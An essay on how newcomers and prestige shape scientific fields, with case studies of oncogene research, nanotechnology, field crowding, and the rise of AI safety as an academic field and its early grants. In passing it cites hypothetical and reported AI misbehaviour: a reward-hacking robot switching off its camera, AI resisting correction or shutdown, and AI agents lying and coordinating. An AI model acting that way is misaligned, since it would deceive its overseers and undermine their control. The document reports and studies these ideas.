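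Molecular biologists and tumour virologists (who study viruses that cause cancer) proposed that certain normal genes can turn into cancer genes, called oncogenes. They argued that this theory explained earlier findings about chemicals, radiation, hormones and viruses. Almost anyone already studying cancer could therefore find a question about oncogenes close to their own work. One laboratory received so many requests for its probes, pieces of DNA used to find particular genes, that a technician made and sent them full-time.

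Fujimura's interviews show how people fitted the new questions to what they already had. A senior scientist who had studied how radiation makes cells cancerous sent a student to learn recombinant DNA methods so they could test whether radiation did this by altering these genes. A graduate student in cellular immunology switched to an oncogene after a professor pointed out that there was funding for it. Another researcher described the work as a series of obvious steps: identify a protein, clone its gene, sequence the gene. The researcher said that this might not solve the problem of cancer but would give some information, and that there was always money for sequencing.

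The National Institutes of Health spent $5.5 million on 54 oncogene projects in 1983 and $103.2 million on 648 in 1987. It had no category for oncogenes before 1983, so some of the increase may be existing work under a new label. But its spending on genetic manipulation in cancer research also rose, from $16.3 million in 1977 to $194.4 million in 1987. In 1983 its National Cancer Institute expected no budget increases, and the institute's director said some other work would have to be cut. Chemotherapy research had already shrunk by about 30% over six years, for what he called scientific reasons. That decline began while oncogene research was still small, so the rush into oncogenes can't be its only cause.

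The field's questions clearly changed, but established newcomers were only part of the reason. The tumour virologists were already in cancer research, and many turned to oncogenes after critics attacked their programme and the institute broke it up. Students and new investigators joined because the work was quick to publish and led to jobs. Fujimura found that by 1984 people were joining mainly because so many others had. The claim that newcomers change what a field studies fits best at the Memorial Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center, where a new head, the molecular biologist Paul Marks, replaced the old leadership with molecular biologists and moved the centre away from immunology. Fujimura's study, unlike the one of the COVID-19 rush, did not measure how eminent the entrants were.

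### New names for old work in nanotechnology

Many scientists who joined nanotechnology hardly had to change their work. Drexler and other early enthusiasts imagined tiny machines that would build things atom by atom. In 2000 the United States started a national programme, and the federal government invested about $20.9 billion through it over the next 15 financial years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015). The field came to be usually defined as the control of matter between about 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre), which includes a lot of existing chemistry and materials science.

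Insiders admitted that scientists were relabelling existing work as nanotechnology. Mark Ratner, who wrote an introduction to the subject, said in Military.com's *"Nano" a Gigantic Label* (2003) that scientists were doing small-scale chemistry, biology and materials science and dressing it up as nanotechnology. A first-hand account in Slate (2016) quotes a colleague who called nanotechnology "a 14-letter fast-track to funding". Its author still met scientists who privately admitted that the word was a convenient label for what they had been doing for years.

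For *Toxicology as a nanoscience?*, Kurath and Maasen (2006) interviewed 15 leading scientists in Europe and the United States who studied the health effects of very small particles. Toxicologists had traditionally called such particles "ultrafine". Some in Germany said grant applications did much better with "nano" in them, and one said the European Union had funded less work on ultrafine particles since the new word appeared. Another said their group had "always been 'nano'" without using the term.

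However, the label sometimes led to new work. Some groups repeated their experiments with manufactured particles instead of those produced by combustion. One toxicologist had applied for a grant to study how to design particles that the body would tolerate, so that they could carry drugs into tumours. Relabelling can therefore change what a field studies after a delay, because the new name brings money for different projects.

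The clearest measurements are of firms. In *Hedging your bets*, Granqvist, Grodal and Woolley cite Woolley's finding that only 298 (18%) of the 1,682 firms in five nanotechnology directories had the relevant capabilities. They also interviewed 59 executives from 51 firms between 2004 and 2006 and checked whether each firm worked at the scale of 1 to 100 nanometres. Of the executives whose firms did, 46% consistently claimed the nanotechnology label. Of the others, 25% did, and another 46% sometimes used it and sometimes avoided it. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance. Some capable firms avoided the label because executives thought it suggested hype and a lack of real products. The sample included only firms that someone already associated with nanotechnology, so these percentages don't describe firms in general.

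There seems to be no similar count for scientists. In *Analysis confirms that nano-related research has strong multidisciplinary roots* (2009), Alan Porter and Jan Youtie found that the research drew on many disciplines, but not many more than other modern research did. This could be because people in several disciplines had given their separate work the same name, but it would also be true of an ordinary new field. Government agencies had trouble classifying research too. The US Government Accountability Office concluded in *Nanotechnology* (2008) that they needed better guidance to report accurately how much of their research addressed the technology's risks.

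The people who opened the field helped cause the confusion. Grodal (2018), in *Field Expansion and Contraction*, found that futurists and government officials first widened the field's boundaries to attract money and support. After the money drew scientists and entrepreneurs, the futurists and officials tried to narrow the boundaries again.

In nanotechnology, too, an eminent scientist opposed a pioneer's questions. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued that Drexler's machines were not feasible and that talk of them running out of control could frighten the public and damage the field's reputation. *Bounding an emerging technology* points out, in connection with their debate, that decisions about whose research counts as nanotechnology affect who gets funding. But chemists had plenty of reason to prefer ordinary chemistry whatever Smalley said. He may also have been right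 that the machines were not feasible, in which case the field had good reason not to study them.

### What happens when a field gets crowded

Crowding could change a field even if every newcomer did good work and labelled it accurately. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in the Web of Science, a database that groups research by subject. They compared 241 subjects with one another and tracked how large subjects changed as they grew.

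The ranking of the most-cited papers changed less from year to year in larger fields. Chu and Evans ranked each field's 50 most-cited papers in one year and again in the next, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the order stayed the same and 0 means the rankings were unrelated. They also estimated how new papers fared in fields of different sizes.

| | Field with 1,000 papers a year | Field with 100,000 papers a year |
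|---|---|---|
| Correlation between one year's top 50 and the next year's | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Median time for a successful paper to reach the most-cited 0.1% | 9 years | Less than 1 year |
| Share of new papers that score as disruptive | 49% | 13% |

A paper scores as disruptive if later authors who cite it tend not to cite the older papers it was based on. The share of papers that score as disruptive was already down to 27% in fields with 10,000 papers a year, so the decline is not confined to the largest fields.

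In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000. Meanwhile, the share going to the least-cited half fell from 43.7% to just over 20%.

Chu and Evans propose two explanations. The first is that readers and reviewers with too much to read judge a new paper by how it relates to papers they already know, so authors tie their work to famous papers, and ideas that don't fit any of them become harder to publish. The second is that new ideas interfere with one another when they arrive too quickly. Chu and Evans compare them to sand falling on a pile. When grains fall slowly, a single one can occasionally set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but when they fall fast, they cause many small slides that disrupt one another. In a small field, a good paper can gain readers for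 years as people find it in other papers' references, whereas in a very large field, the few new papers that become prominent do so almost at once. This might favour eminent newcomers, whose papers people notice immediately, but Chu and Evans did not test that.

They did examine whether the change came from new people or from the field's size. Veteran researchers also cited the best-known papers more as their field grew, and the field's current size mattered much more than its size when they joined. This counts against the content claim, because the change wasn't limited to newcomers.

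Chu and Evans could not rule out other causes. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, they consider that small fields may try many directions until they settle on a productive set of core papers, which then helps them grow. The settled core would then be a cause of growth rather than a result of it. Field size still had an effect after they allowed for the passage of time, but this doesn't fully rule out that explanation. Chance may also explain part of the difference in rankings. In a small field, a handful of citations can separate the 10th most-cited paper from the 40th, so luck alone will reorder the list from year to year. Critics also dispute whether the disruption score measures innovation.

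Artificial intelligence may be making the crowding worse. FQxI's *Risky Business* describes a study in which Evans and other colleagues examined 41 million papers. They found that authors who used AI published more than three times as many papers as those who didn't, and that AI tools favoured established fields over new ideas.

### Staying with a topic after bad news

*Academic Bubbles* (Lowery, Sockin and Tranchero, 2026) presents an economic model of why researchers might crowd into a topic and then stay when its prospects worsen. Each field in the model has at most one active topic. Researchers can work on it or search for a new one, and both take effort. A topic is either significant or not, and everyone sees the same imperfect signal of which it is. A significant topic makes society more productive when it matures, while an insignificant one makes society less productive because it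 has misdirected people's efforts. Researchers benefit when a topic turns out well, but they also collect citations and prestige while they work on an active topic, and get none while they search for a new one.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a significant topic is worth 1 and an insignificant one is worth −1. A topic with a 70% chance of being significant is then worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. If bad news lowers that chance to 40%, the value falls to 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so researchers should look for another topic. They would do so if their rewards depended only on the topic's value. But if staying also brings citations worth 0.3, a researcher expects to gain 0.1 from staying, and may prefer that to an uncertain search.

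Lowery and colleagues call this an academic bubble. In their model, researchers always abandon a topic after bad news if they don't care about citations and prestige. If these rewards are strong enough, researchers stay until the topic matures, even if nobody is fooled.

Paying researchers only for topics that turn out well would remove the bubbles, but it would also expose researchers to a lot of risk and tempt them to leave the work to others. In the model, this can leave too few people doing research, or none. Society may then do better to reward all research and accept some bubbles.

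To test the model, Lowery and colleagues used 857,025 papers on human genes from 1980 to 2018, treating each gene as a topic. They measured a gene's importance by how many diseases researchers had linked to it in genome-wide association studies, which scan the whole genome, so the results don't depend on which genes were already popular. Papers on genes with fewer earlier papers than the median received 0.2 fewer citations a year than papers on better-studied genes of similar importance, compared with an overall average of 2.85 citations a year.

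Popular genes may still be better subjects in ways that this measure misses. Lowery and colleagues therefore also ran a test based on whether a gene has a counterpart in mice, because genes that do tend to be studied more. They again found fewer citations for understudied genes. But a mouse counterpart may also allow better experiments, which would earn more citations regardless of how popular the gene is.

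Senior researchers and those employed by the National Institutes of Health itself worked on less crowded genes. This fits the model, because their careers depend less on citations, and it is some evidence against blaming crowding on established scholars. There was weaker evidence that researchers outside the top ten universities also crowded less. If that holds up, prestige is associated with more crowding, even though seniority is associated with less.

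None of this shows that researchers stay with a gene after discouraging results about it. Lowery and colleagues say their next step is to study how crowding changed after genome-wide results were released. *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse* comes closer, with evidence that biomedical subfields kept receiving grants after interest in them had collapsed. Some of this may be ordinary delay, since grants take a long time to plan and spend.

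Crowding also explains only part of why a few genes get so much attention. Stoeger and Nunes Amaral (2022), in *The characteristics of early-stage research into human genes*, cite research that attributes this attention mainly to physical, chemical and biological properties that made some genes' products easier to study with early methods. *Less Than Half Gene Citations Stem from Gene Regulatory Networks* (2021) attributes roughly a quarter of gene studies to earlier attention attracting more. But early technical limits don't explain why neglect continues. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* found that scientists still ignored highly promising genes they could have studied with current technology.

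### What a field gains from the rush

The standard techniques that narrowed cancer research also let more people do it. Laboratories far from Harvard or Stanford could order the same materials and look up DNA sequences in shared databases, and each could run more experiments on the same budget. The techniques also made some questions answerable for the first time. One of Fujimura's interviewees explained that biochemists had mostly described what happened in a cell, whereas genetic methods let them change one part and find out whether the cell needed it.

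Shared materials also make results easier to check. According to Kurath and Maasen, specially made reference particles let toxicologists studying ultrafine particles compare and reproduce one another's tests. When each group studies its own particles by its own method, the field may look more varied, but its members will find it harder to tell which results are right.

When more people work on a topic, they can also find out sooner that it is a bad one. *Research Waves* (Baccara, Levy and Razin, 2024) models career-motivated researchers who commit to one of two risky fields. News about a field arrives more often when more people work in it, but the researchers can't switch afterwards, so those who chose badly don't benefit from finding out sooner.

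Crowding may hold back theories more than tools. According to a blog post about Chu and Evans's study, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), their hypothesis is very plausible except for techniques that a small laboratory can easily test for itself. The post gives the examples of deep learning and CRISPR, a gene-editing method, which both spread quickly through large fields, as recombinant DNA techniques had earlier.

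The practical results in genetics are mixed. Lowery and colleagues found that clinical research cited papers on crowded genes more often, while companies' patents cited them less. Before trying a treatment on patients, doctors may need the many overlapping studies that a crowded subject produces, whereas companies may have a better chance of finding something to patent where fewer people have looked.

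## How did eminent academics come to work on AI safety?

The fullest account by a participant of how academics took up AI safety is a series of posts that David Krueger published in 2026. He began a master's degree in Montreal in 2013, with Bengio as one of his supervisors, and is now a professor there. He isn't neutral, since he runs a non-profit called Evitable and wants governments to prevent superintelligent AI, meaning AI much smarter than people in every area. He also wrote the posts after many of his early critics had come to agree with him, which may affect how he remembers them. In one post he implied that Russell had started speaking about the risk after Bostrom's 2014 book on it, and he corrected this in the next.

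### Outsiders and a young philosopher

Yudkowsky was about 20 and had no degree when he founded his institute in 2000. Its first aim was to build advanced AI sooner, but he later concluded that such AI would be dangerous unless someone worked out how to give it the right goals. Bostrom was three years past his doctorate and on a postdoctoral fellowship in 2003, when he published a philosophy paper that popularised a thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and that uses up everything else in the world to make them. He was established by 2014, and Transformer counts him among the established academics who brought the subject to machine learning researchers.

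Alan Turing and I. J. Good both fit the timing claim, if the field began with them. Krueger (2023) pointed out in a magazine article, *Facing AI extinction*, that Turing had warned people to expect "machines to take control". Turing said this in 1951, when he was already a Fellow of the Royal Society. Good, his wartime colleague, argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Neither started a research programme on how to prevent the danger, and hardly anyone else did for decades. The people who eventually turned this concern into a job were outsiders.

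### Why Russell's standing didn't settle the matter

Russell, a Berkeley professor who had co-written the standard AI textbook, was the first leading computer scientist of his generation to campaign on AI safety. He raised it on a panel at a major AI conference in 2013, and in April 2014 he published an article with physicists including Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark, warning that people might lose control of AI. He started 13 years after Yudkowsky founded his institute, but well before most of his colleagues took any interest.

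Krueger thought Russell's support ought to end the claim that no serious people were worried, but the deep learning researchers around Krueger dismissed Russell as a "GOFAI" researcher. The term is short for "good old-fashioned AI", the older tradition of programming machines with explicit rules and logic, and deep learning researchers thought that tradition had lost. The label was unfair, since Russell had also published on machine learning. Reporters went to Hinton, Bengio and LeCun for expert opinions, and Krueger recalls all three playing down the risk.

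Bengio's early reaction is the best documented. *Diary of a Doomer*, the first of Krueger's posts, describes Bengio saying people worried because they "read too much science fiction". He dismissed the concerns on Canadian radio after Bostrom's book came out, and posted the interview to his research group's mailing list. Krueger disagreed, and the argument ran to 66 replies, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. In person, Bengio argued that whales have bigger brains than humans but aren't superintelligent.

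In these cases, prestige seems to have helped mainly within a narrow field. Russell was one of the best-known people in AI, yet his reputation did little for him among researchers in another branch of it. Similarly, Hubby's standing among biochemical geneticists apparently didn't help him with population geneticists. Hawking, who was far more famous than either, got the subject into the newspapers, but the coverage mostly annoyed AI researchers.

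Russell may also have failed because nobody in 2014 could point to an AI system that looked remotely able to escape human control, so deep learning researchers might have ignored the same argument from one of their own. Hinton and Bengio did better in 2023, but they had both a reputation in deep learning and ChatGPT to point to, so we can't tell from their success which mattered.

Russell's reputation mattered more to other audiences. In 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, which gave doctoral students a place to study AI safety at a leading university.

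### What early entry cost

Krueger arrived in Montreal unsure whether the experts had good reasons not to worry about extinction, looked forward to AI replacing humanity, or hadn't thought about it. He found that most hadn't thought about it. When a labmate asked over drinks what would happen after AI surpassed people, Krueger answered that it would "eat the earth", and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy. He later told Canadian MPs that extinction had been a taboo topic for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared that talking about it would hurt their careers. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models, told Transformer that academics were as suspicious of the alignment community as they would be of someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

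Krueger was more optimistic in an email he sent during the mailing-list argument, which he reprints in his post. He wrote that the study of these risks was "rapidly evolving into a reputable scientific field". His own career also survived, and he became a professor soon after 2020. But the experiences of people who kept quiet or gave up would be better evidence of how speaking up could hurt a researcher, and those people have less reason to write about them.

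The risk was smaller for Russell, who had tenure and a famous textbook. In this respect he resembles the senior geologists in Messeri's study, who took up continental drift while it was still disreputable. But Russell is only one case, and most of AI's senior figures stayed away from AI safety.

The subject gained some respectability in 2016 with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané. The paper described practical ways a machine learning system could go wrong. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its own camera. Steinhardt and Christiano were still doctoral students, and the others were young researchers at Google and OpenAI. The first workshop on AI safety at a top machine learning conference took place around the same time. In this case, junior machine learning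 researchers, some of them at prestigious companies, seem to have done more to win over their field than an eminent man from outside it.

People who argued for AI safety mostly got polite responses. Krueger remembers telling strangers at conferences that he worked on stopping AI from killing everyone. They said that was cool, then told him about their own work on computer vision. Bengio had at first called the worry nonsense, then came to think it was valid and good for a few people to study, but less pressing than other problems. Andrew Ng, another leading deep learning researcher, had compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

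### Language models make alignment useful

Interest grew much faster from 2020, according to Krueger, for a practical reason. That year OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could do many tasks but often didn't do the one its user wanted. Getting such models to follow instructions was an alignment problem, and solving it would make for a better product.

Alignment researchers already had a method in which people compare pairs of a model's outputs and choose the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices, and further training then pushes the first model towards outputs the reward model scores highly. Christiano and colleagues published a version in 2017 that taught simulated robots and game-playing programs. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than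 a hundred times larger.

Krueger recalls that professors once told students who wanted to work on alignment that it was a waste of time. He had seen the same thing in the early days of deep learning. Within a few years, most researchers accepted alignment as a core technical problem and adopted the pioneers' methods. But he found that they usually didn't think the problem threatened humanity's existence, which was the concern that had motivated the pioneers.

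A different group began to approach Krueger in 2021 and 2022. These were professors and other researchers who had been in AI at least as long as he had, and they were now afraid. Some asked him what they should do. If he remembers the dates correctly, serious concern was spreading among established academics before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Many still only hinted at the subject to see how others would react. In a magazine article of April 2023, Krueger also asked why so many AI researchers still dismissed the risk.

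### Hinton, Bengio and the statement of 2023

Bengio went public first, in March 2023, when he signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Matuschak, in *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk*, quotes him as saying a few days later that progress had accelerated unexpectedly, that his opinion had changed, and that he "probably would not have signed such a letter a year ago". Hinton, aged 75, left Google at the end of April after a decade there so that he could speak freely. He told *The New York Times* that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so.

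On 30 May 2023, eminent academics signed a one-sentence statement that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported more than 350 signatories, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The eminent signatories didn't organise the *Statement on AI Risk*. Krueger says he initiated it, and the Center for AI Safety published it. The centre was a small non-profit that Dan Hendrycks had founded after finishing his doctorate at Berkeley, according to TIME's *Dan Hendrycks*. In its introduction to the statement, the centre explained that people could find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took them seriously. A researcher who is privately worried may keep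 quiet because nobody else seems worried. A public list of names solves this problem because everyone on it can see the others, and famous names work better because more people recognise them.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) promoted the statement by listing its eminent signatories, including three Turing Award winners, the people who wrote the standard textbooks on AI and deep learning, and the two most cited computer scientists. It also listed the inventor of a technology for internet telephone calls and a former president of Estonia. According to The Logic's *Doom Inc*, another non-profit, the Future of Life Institute, privately cited the involvement of Bengio, Hinton and Amodei to persuade someone who had signed the March letter to sign something further. Less eminent people were recruiting eminent ones for the reasons Frickel and Gross give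 in their theory, and then using their names to recruit others.

The statement seems to have helped with governments. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, shared it and said his government was looking at the matter very carefully. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* contrasts this with a White House briefing a few months earlier, where the press secretary laughed at a question about extinction. By the time of the newsletter, the White House had published a research plan that mentioned existential risk. But the plan must have been in preparation before the statement came out, so the statement can't have caused that change.

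Prestige didn't persuade everyone in AI. In *Cohere for AI head urges 'a more serious discussion' on AI risk*, Brownell (2023) reported criticism of the statement that June from AI leaders, including Sara Hooker, who led the AI company Cohere's research lab. Others complained that talk of extinction distracted from harm AI was already doing.

### What Hinton and Bengio have done since

Hinton has mostly given warnings. In November 2026 he told Kennedy that companies were creating "alien beings" that could threaten humanity (Kennedy, 2026, *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*). He has lent his name to an annual lecture series in Toronto but hasn't started a laboratory or a large research programme on safety.

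Bengio now works on AI safety. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks that governments commissioned after a summit in Britain in November 2023. Its first two full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that is trying to build AI that is safe by design and can act as a check on other AI systems. It began with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, and in September 2026 LawZero (2026) announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany.

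In the autumn of 2026 Bengio briefed the United Nations Security Council, where the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also spoke. A few days later he published an open letter (*Bengio*, 2026) to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work", calling on people who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies.

### Status, evidence or usefulness?

The main arrivals came at quite different moments.

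| When | Who | Standing beforehand | What had recently happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2003 | Yudkowsky, Bostrom | None in computer science | Nothing decisive in AI |
| 2013 | Russell | Professor and textbook author | AlexNet's success in 2012 |
| 2016 | Amodei, Christiano and their co-authors | Students and young company researchers | Rapid progress in deep learning |
| From 2020 | Many machine learning researchers | Mixed | GPT-3 |
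| 2023 | Bengio, Hinton | Turing Award winners | ChatGPT and GPT-4 |

Status-seeking doesn't explain Russell's entry well. He took up a cause that embarrassed many of his colleagues, and the most fashionable people in AI thought less of him for it. Status-seeking doesn't explain Hinton's or Bengio's entry much better. Both already had the Turing Award, Hinton gave up a post at Google, and each had to say in public that his life's work might be dangerous. They gained attention, and Bengio also gained money and official roles, but they could have had plenty of all three by continuing to promote AI.

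Self-interest is more plausible as an explanation of why eminent academics came to AI safety late. Krueger suggests that in 2014 Hinton, Bengio and LeCun were finally succeeding after years as underdogs, and didn't want to hear that success might be a problem. Bengio now writes in his open letter that he couldn't face the idea that his work could do harm, and that he fell into "motivated reasoning" so that he could keep doing it. This differs from the self-interest Hanson describes, in which a cautious person waits for a subject to become respectable before claiming it, because Bengio had a personal reason to hope the concern was unfounded.

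Status may also explain why some people followed them. Signing a statement is safer once Turing Award winners have signed it, whether people want to be associated with the winners or simply trust their judgement.

The timing of Hinton's and Bengio's shifts best fits the explanation that new evidence changed their minds. Both changed their public positions within about six months of ChatGPT's release, and both said this was partly because AI had progressed faster than they expected. Carlini describes a similar change in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*. He recalls representing Google in 2019 at a discussion of GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI thought might be dangerous, where he went to argue that OpenAI was being unreasonable. GPT-2 did no harm, but Carlini now thinks he was right only because the model was too incompetent to do any, and that the people who worried about later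 models had the better argument.

New evidence can't be the whole explanation, because people responded to the same evidence at very different times. Krueger, then an outsider who had taken only a few related courses as an undergraduate, became alarmed in 2012 after watching Hinton's online lectures. Hinton himself became alarmed more than ten years later. LeCun knew the technology as well as Hinton and Bengio and saw the same systems, but he has remained a sceptic. He worked for Meta in 2023, and none of its leaders signed the May statement.

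Most of the argument was also old by 2023. The main change was that the danger seemed likely to arrive sooner. On his website, Bengio lists five main reasons for taking catastrophic risk seriously. One is that many experts think superhuman abilities could arrive within years, which does depend on recent progress. Two others are that digital machines have advantages over biological ones and that even a small chance of an enormous catastrophe deserves attention. Bostrom had made both points in 2014.

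That is a good enough reason to wait for someone who, like Hanson, thinks early work on a distant problem is usually wasted. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that one should wait to work on most problems until they appear in a substantial form, though there could be exceptions. By that standard, Hinton and Bengio started working on AI safety at about the right time and the pioneers started too early.

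Practical usefulness as a motive fits the largest group, the machine learning researchers who came from 2020 onwards. They arrived when alignment methods began to make language models work better, and most of them adopted the methods without sharing the fear of extinction. This motive doesn't fit the most eminent entrants. Russell spoke out seven years before GPT-3, when alignment had no commercial value. Hinton, who left his company, and Bengio, who told people to leave theirs, talked about extinction and loss of control.

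The three explanations therefore apply mostly to different people, and together they roughly resemble Hanson's sequence. Most researchers came because of usefulness, and the two laureates because of evidence. Status probably delayed the laureates more than it attracted them. The claim about most researchers rests mainly on Krueger's memory. A much better test would be to count who first published on alignment in each year, and record their earlier citations and whether they mentioned extinction.

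### Did the pioneers keep their credit?

Total citation counts are nearly useless here. CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* calls Bengio the most cited living scientist, but he earned almost all of those citations with deep learning. A fair comparison would count only citations in AI safety papers, to see whether citations of Yudkowsky's institute and Bostrom fell after 2023 relative to citations of newcomers.

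Individual documents suggest that established scholars did acknowledge the pioneers. The 2009 edition of Russell's textbook referred readers to Yudkowsky's work on "friendly AI", four years before Russell spoke out. In early 2015 the Future of Life Institute published a list of research priorities that Russell had helped to write. It discussed "corrigible" systems, which don't resist being corrected or shut down, and cited the paper in which Nate Soares, Yudkowsky and colleagues had introduced the problem. Acknowledgement has become vaguer since. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio explains some recent misbehaviour by "instrumental goals", such as staying in operation, that help with almost any other goal. He doesn't name Steve Omohundro or Bostrom, who developed this idea between about 2008 and 2014, though scientists often stop naming the source of an idea once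 it is in common use. In his open letter he wonders whether the world would be better off if he and his colleagues had listened to "those who warned us much earlier", but doesn't say who they were.

The press release for the 2023 statement is the clearest case of pioneers being overlooked in favour of more prestigious academics. Its list of notable signatories does not include Yudkowsky, Bostrom or Krueger, although Krueger says the statement was his idea. The centre had a good reason to lead with prizewinners and textbook writers, since it wanted to impress journalists and politicians, and the people who had been warning longest benefited when the statement was taken seriously. But anyone who learned about the subject from the press release would have thought that Hinton and Bengio had discovered it.

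The record on invitations is more favourable. In February 2026 Aaronson (2026) announced that he was hosting Soares at the University of Texas to discuss *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares's book with Yudkowsky. A month later Soares gave an interview for the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Its introduction recalls the "godfathers" of AI travelling the world to warn of extinction a few years earlier, and presents Soares as someone who kept going after public attention had moved on. Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'* that Hinton gave the stage to Christiano at the Hinton Lectures in November 2026. Hinton, a newcomer to the field, used his fame to direct an audience to someone who had worked on alignment before him.

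Public roles are more unequal, but some pioneers have prominent ones too. Bengio chairs the international AI safety report and has addressed the UN Security Council. Christiano became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Amodei, who led the 2016 paper, runs Anthropic. Yudkowsky has no comparable post, and Oxford closed Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in 2024 after years of friction with the university's philosophy faculty. The pioneers who gained prominent roles had trained in science and worked at leading universities and companies. Yudkowsky had no such credentials, and his views are more extreme than most governments would want in an adviser, so his lack of a post may have little to do with Hinton or Bengio.

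In June 2022, Hanson complained that the conversation about AI risk had grown and no longer included him, though he had debated the subject with Yudkowsky on their shared blog in 2008. His complaint is a less clear case of his own theory than it first appears, because AI Impacts, a research group within the field, had interviewed him less than three years before. *Robin Hanson asks "Why Not Wait On AI Risk?"*, a forum post about his complaint, observed that he had been quiet for a while. This was only partly fair. The list of his writings on AI in Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* has a gap from 2013 to 2019, but it includes two pieces from 2019 and two from 2022.

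Some people had also decided that Hanson wasn't worth answering. Under another forum post, *Linkpost*, a reader wrote that he gave his own argument that AI is safe without engaging with the arguments for risk, which left the reader with little motivation to engage with him. Hanson puts the chance that a rapid AI takeoff ends the world below 1%, so he had few allies in a field that people mostly join because they are worried. His complaint did bring him some attention. Hanania invited both him and Yudkowsky onto a podcast, and only Hanson accepted. Hanson later took part in a long debate, which readers of *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate* discussed afterwards.

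The timing also counts against blaming the most eminent newcomers. Hanson wrote his complaint five months before ChatGPT appeared and nearly a year before Hinton and Bengio joined the discussion of AI safety.

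## Did prestige decide who got AI safety money?

Money is easier to trace than credit, because many funders publish whom they paid and how much. Eminent academics helped bring new money into AI safety and received a good part of it. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the pioneers' best-known organisation, also got larger grants after well-known professors began receiving money from the same funder. Funders have given far more since 2022, but it is harder to tell who gained most in those years.

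### The first competition

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico and published an open letter calling for research on keeping AI safe. Leading researchers from universities and companies signed it, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) quotes his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." So prestige helped to raise the money before anyone decided who would get it.

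About 300 researchers and groups applied for a total of $105 million, and 37 got grants. The total awarded is uncertain. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) puts it at $7.1 million, but the grants it lists add up to $6.7 million. The institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, a later web page, gives $6.5 million. The table sorts the grants listed in the annual report by what the lead researcher was doing in 2015.

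| Lead researcher | Names | Grants | Total | Median grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already working on risks from advanced AI | Baum, Bostrom, Christiano, Cotton-Barratt, Evans, Fallenstein, Grace, Ramana Kumar, Salamon, Sotala, Steinhardt | 11 | $2.55 million | $100,000 |
| Full professors of computer science | Aiken, Conitzer, Dietterich, Parkes, Rossi, Russell, Selman, Vardi, Veloso, Weld, Wellman, Wooldridge | 12 | $2.14 million | $200,000 |
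| Others, mostly junior academics | Asaro, Ermon, Herd, Li, Liang, Ouyang, Platzer, Roff, Rubinstein, Steunebrink, Wallach, Webb, Weller, Ziebart | 14 | $2.01 million | $128,000 |

People already working on the risks got 38% of the money, but more than half of that was one $1.5 million grant to Bostrom for a research centre on AI strategy. The professors' grants were typically twice as large as theirs. Russell counts as a professor here, though he had been speaking about the risk for two years. He got $342,727, slightly more than MIRI's two grants combined.

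The gap in grant size is weak evidence of favouritism, because it may only reflect how much people asked for. Professors often have students to pay, while some of the pioneers' projects were very small, such as one by Kaj Sotala for $20,000.

Open Philanthropy, which recommends grants on behalf of wealthy donors, added $1,186,000 to Musk's money to fund more of the good proposals. It thought the panel had judged proposals on quality, without unduly favouring either mainstream academics or existing safety researchers. It also suspected that the competition had put off some eminent applicants. The institute had told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some applicants from leading institutions with strong proposals then dropped out.

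One of the reviewers was Amodei, then a young machine learning researcher who was advising Open Philanthropy. According to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute*, he argued for 11 proposals that would probably have failed in the first round without him. Ten of them passed that round and four got grants, so a well-informed junior researcher may have decided about a tenth of the awards.

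### How outside academics judged MIRI

In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. Open Philanthropy instead gave $500,000 for one year, which MIRI (2016) described as the largest grant it had received to date.

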